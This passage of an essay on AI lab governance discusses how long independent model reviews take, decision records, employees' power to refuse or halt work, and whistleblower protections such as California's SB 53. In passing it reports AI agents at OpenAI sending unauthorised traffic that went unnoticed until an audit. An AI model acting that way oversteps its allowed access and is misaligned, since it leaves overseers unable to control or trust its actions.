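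A committee that meets every few months might still discover problems too late. OpenAI's engineers had complete access to their own systems and noticed some unauthorised traffic from their AI agents in May 2026, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A committee would probably have taken longer, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would have ended well before anyone knew there was a reason to worry.

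Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team needed to check it. Comparing the two times wouldn't prove that a model was safe, since a long review can still be bad. But it would show whether the company was building each new model before anyone had finished checking the last one.

They also want a written record of each important decision, including who challenged it and who overruled them. The public would learn who made the decision, but only the supervisor would know who had objected, so a junior researcher could object without risking a career. But a manager whose name is on every decision might choose whatever is easiest to defend, just as surgeons can improve their published death rates by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the person by whether they had listened to warnings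 and explained the choice, even if it turned out badly.

### What employees can do

Unlike trustees and evaluators, employees can refuse to do the work. In 2023, OpenAI's staff acted together to overturn a board decision and bring back an executive, at a time when many of them expected to sell shares. A strike against a profitable training run would be harder to organise, because each participant would have something to lose and a rival company might offer jobs to anyone willing to carry on.

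In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning carried weight because he had helped to build the models. But he could no longer object to the next training run, and one researcher's departure doesn't stop a company of more than 5,000 people. Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days later, but there is no good evidence that the resignation influenced it.

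Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of alignment methods at Anthropic, stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His example suggests that a senior employee can warn the public very strongly without leaving. It is less clear whether a junior employee could, or whether the company would tolerate one who made public details about a particular model.

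Protection for people who speak up has improved but has gaps. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to pass its reports to the directors at least every three months. It also protects employees who report a serious danger, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A pre-training researcher like Coxon might not qualify, even though he could be among the first to notice a problem.

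Toyota gives its factory workers more than that. Any of them can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company could let any researcher halt an experiment for a day while someone independent reviews it. Some of the halts would be mistakes, but a day is a small loss compared with the six weeks Anthropic has already accepted.

Employees' power to refuse may not last, because it depends on the company needing them, and AI was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026. If that share keeps growing, a walkout that would stop a training run this year might barely delay one a few years from now. Researchers who want a formal right to halt dangerous work should ask for it soon. An employee with a serious concern should usually put it in writing to someone who has to reply, and go to the evaluators or the state if nobody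 replies. Resigning makes more sense when those routes have failed, or when staying would mean doing the dangerous work oneself.
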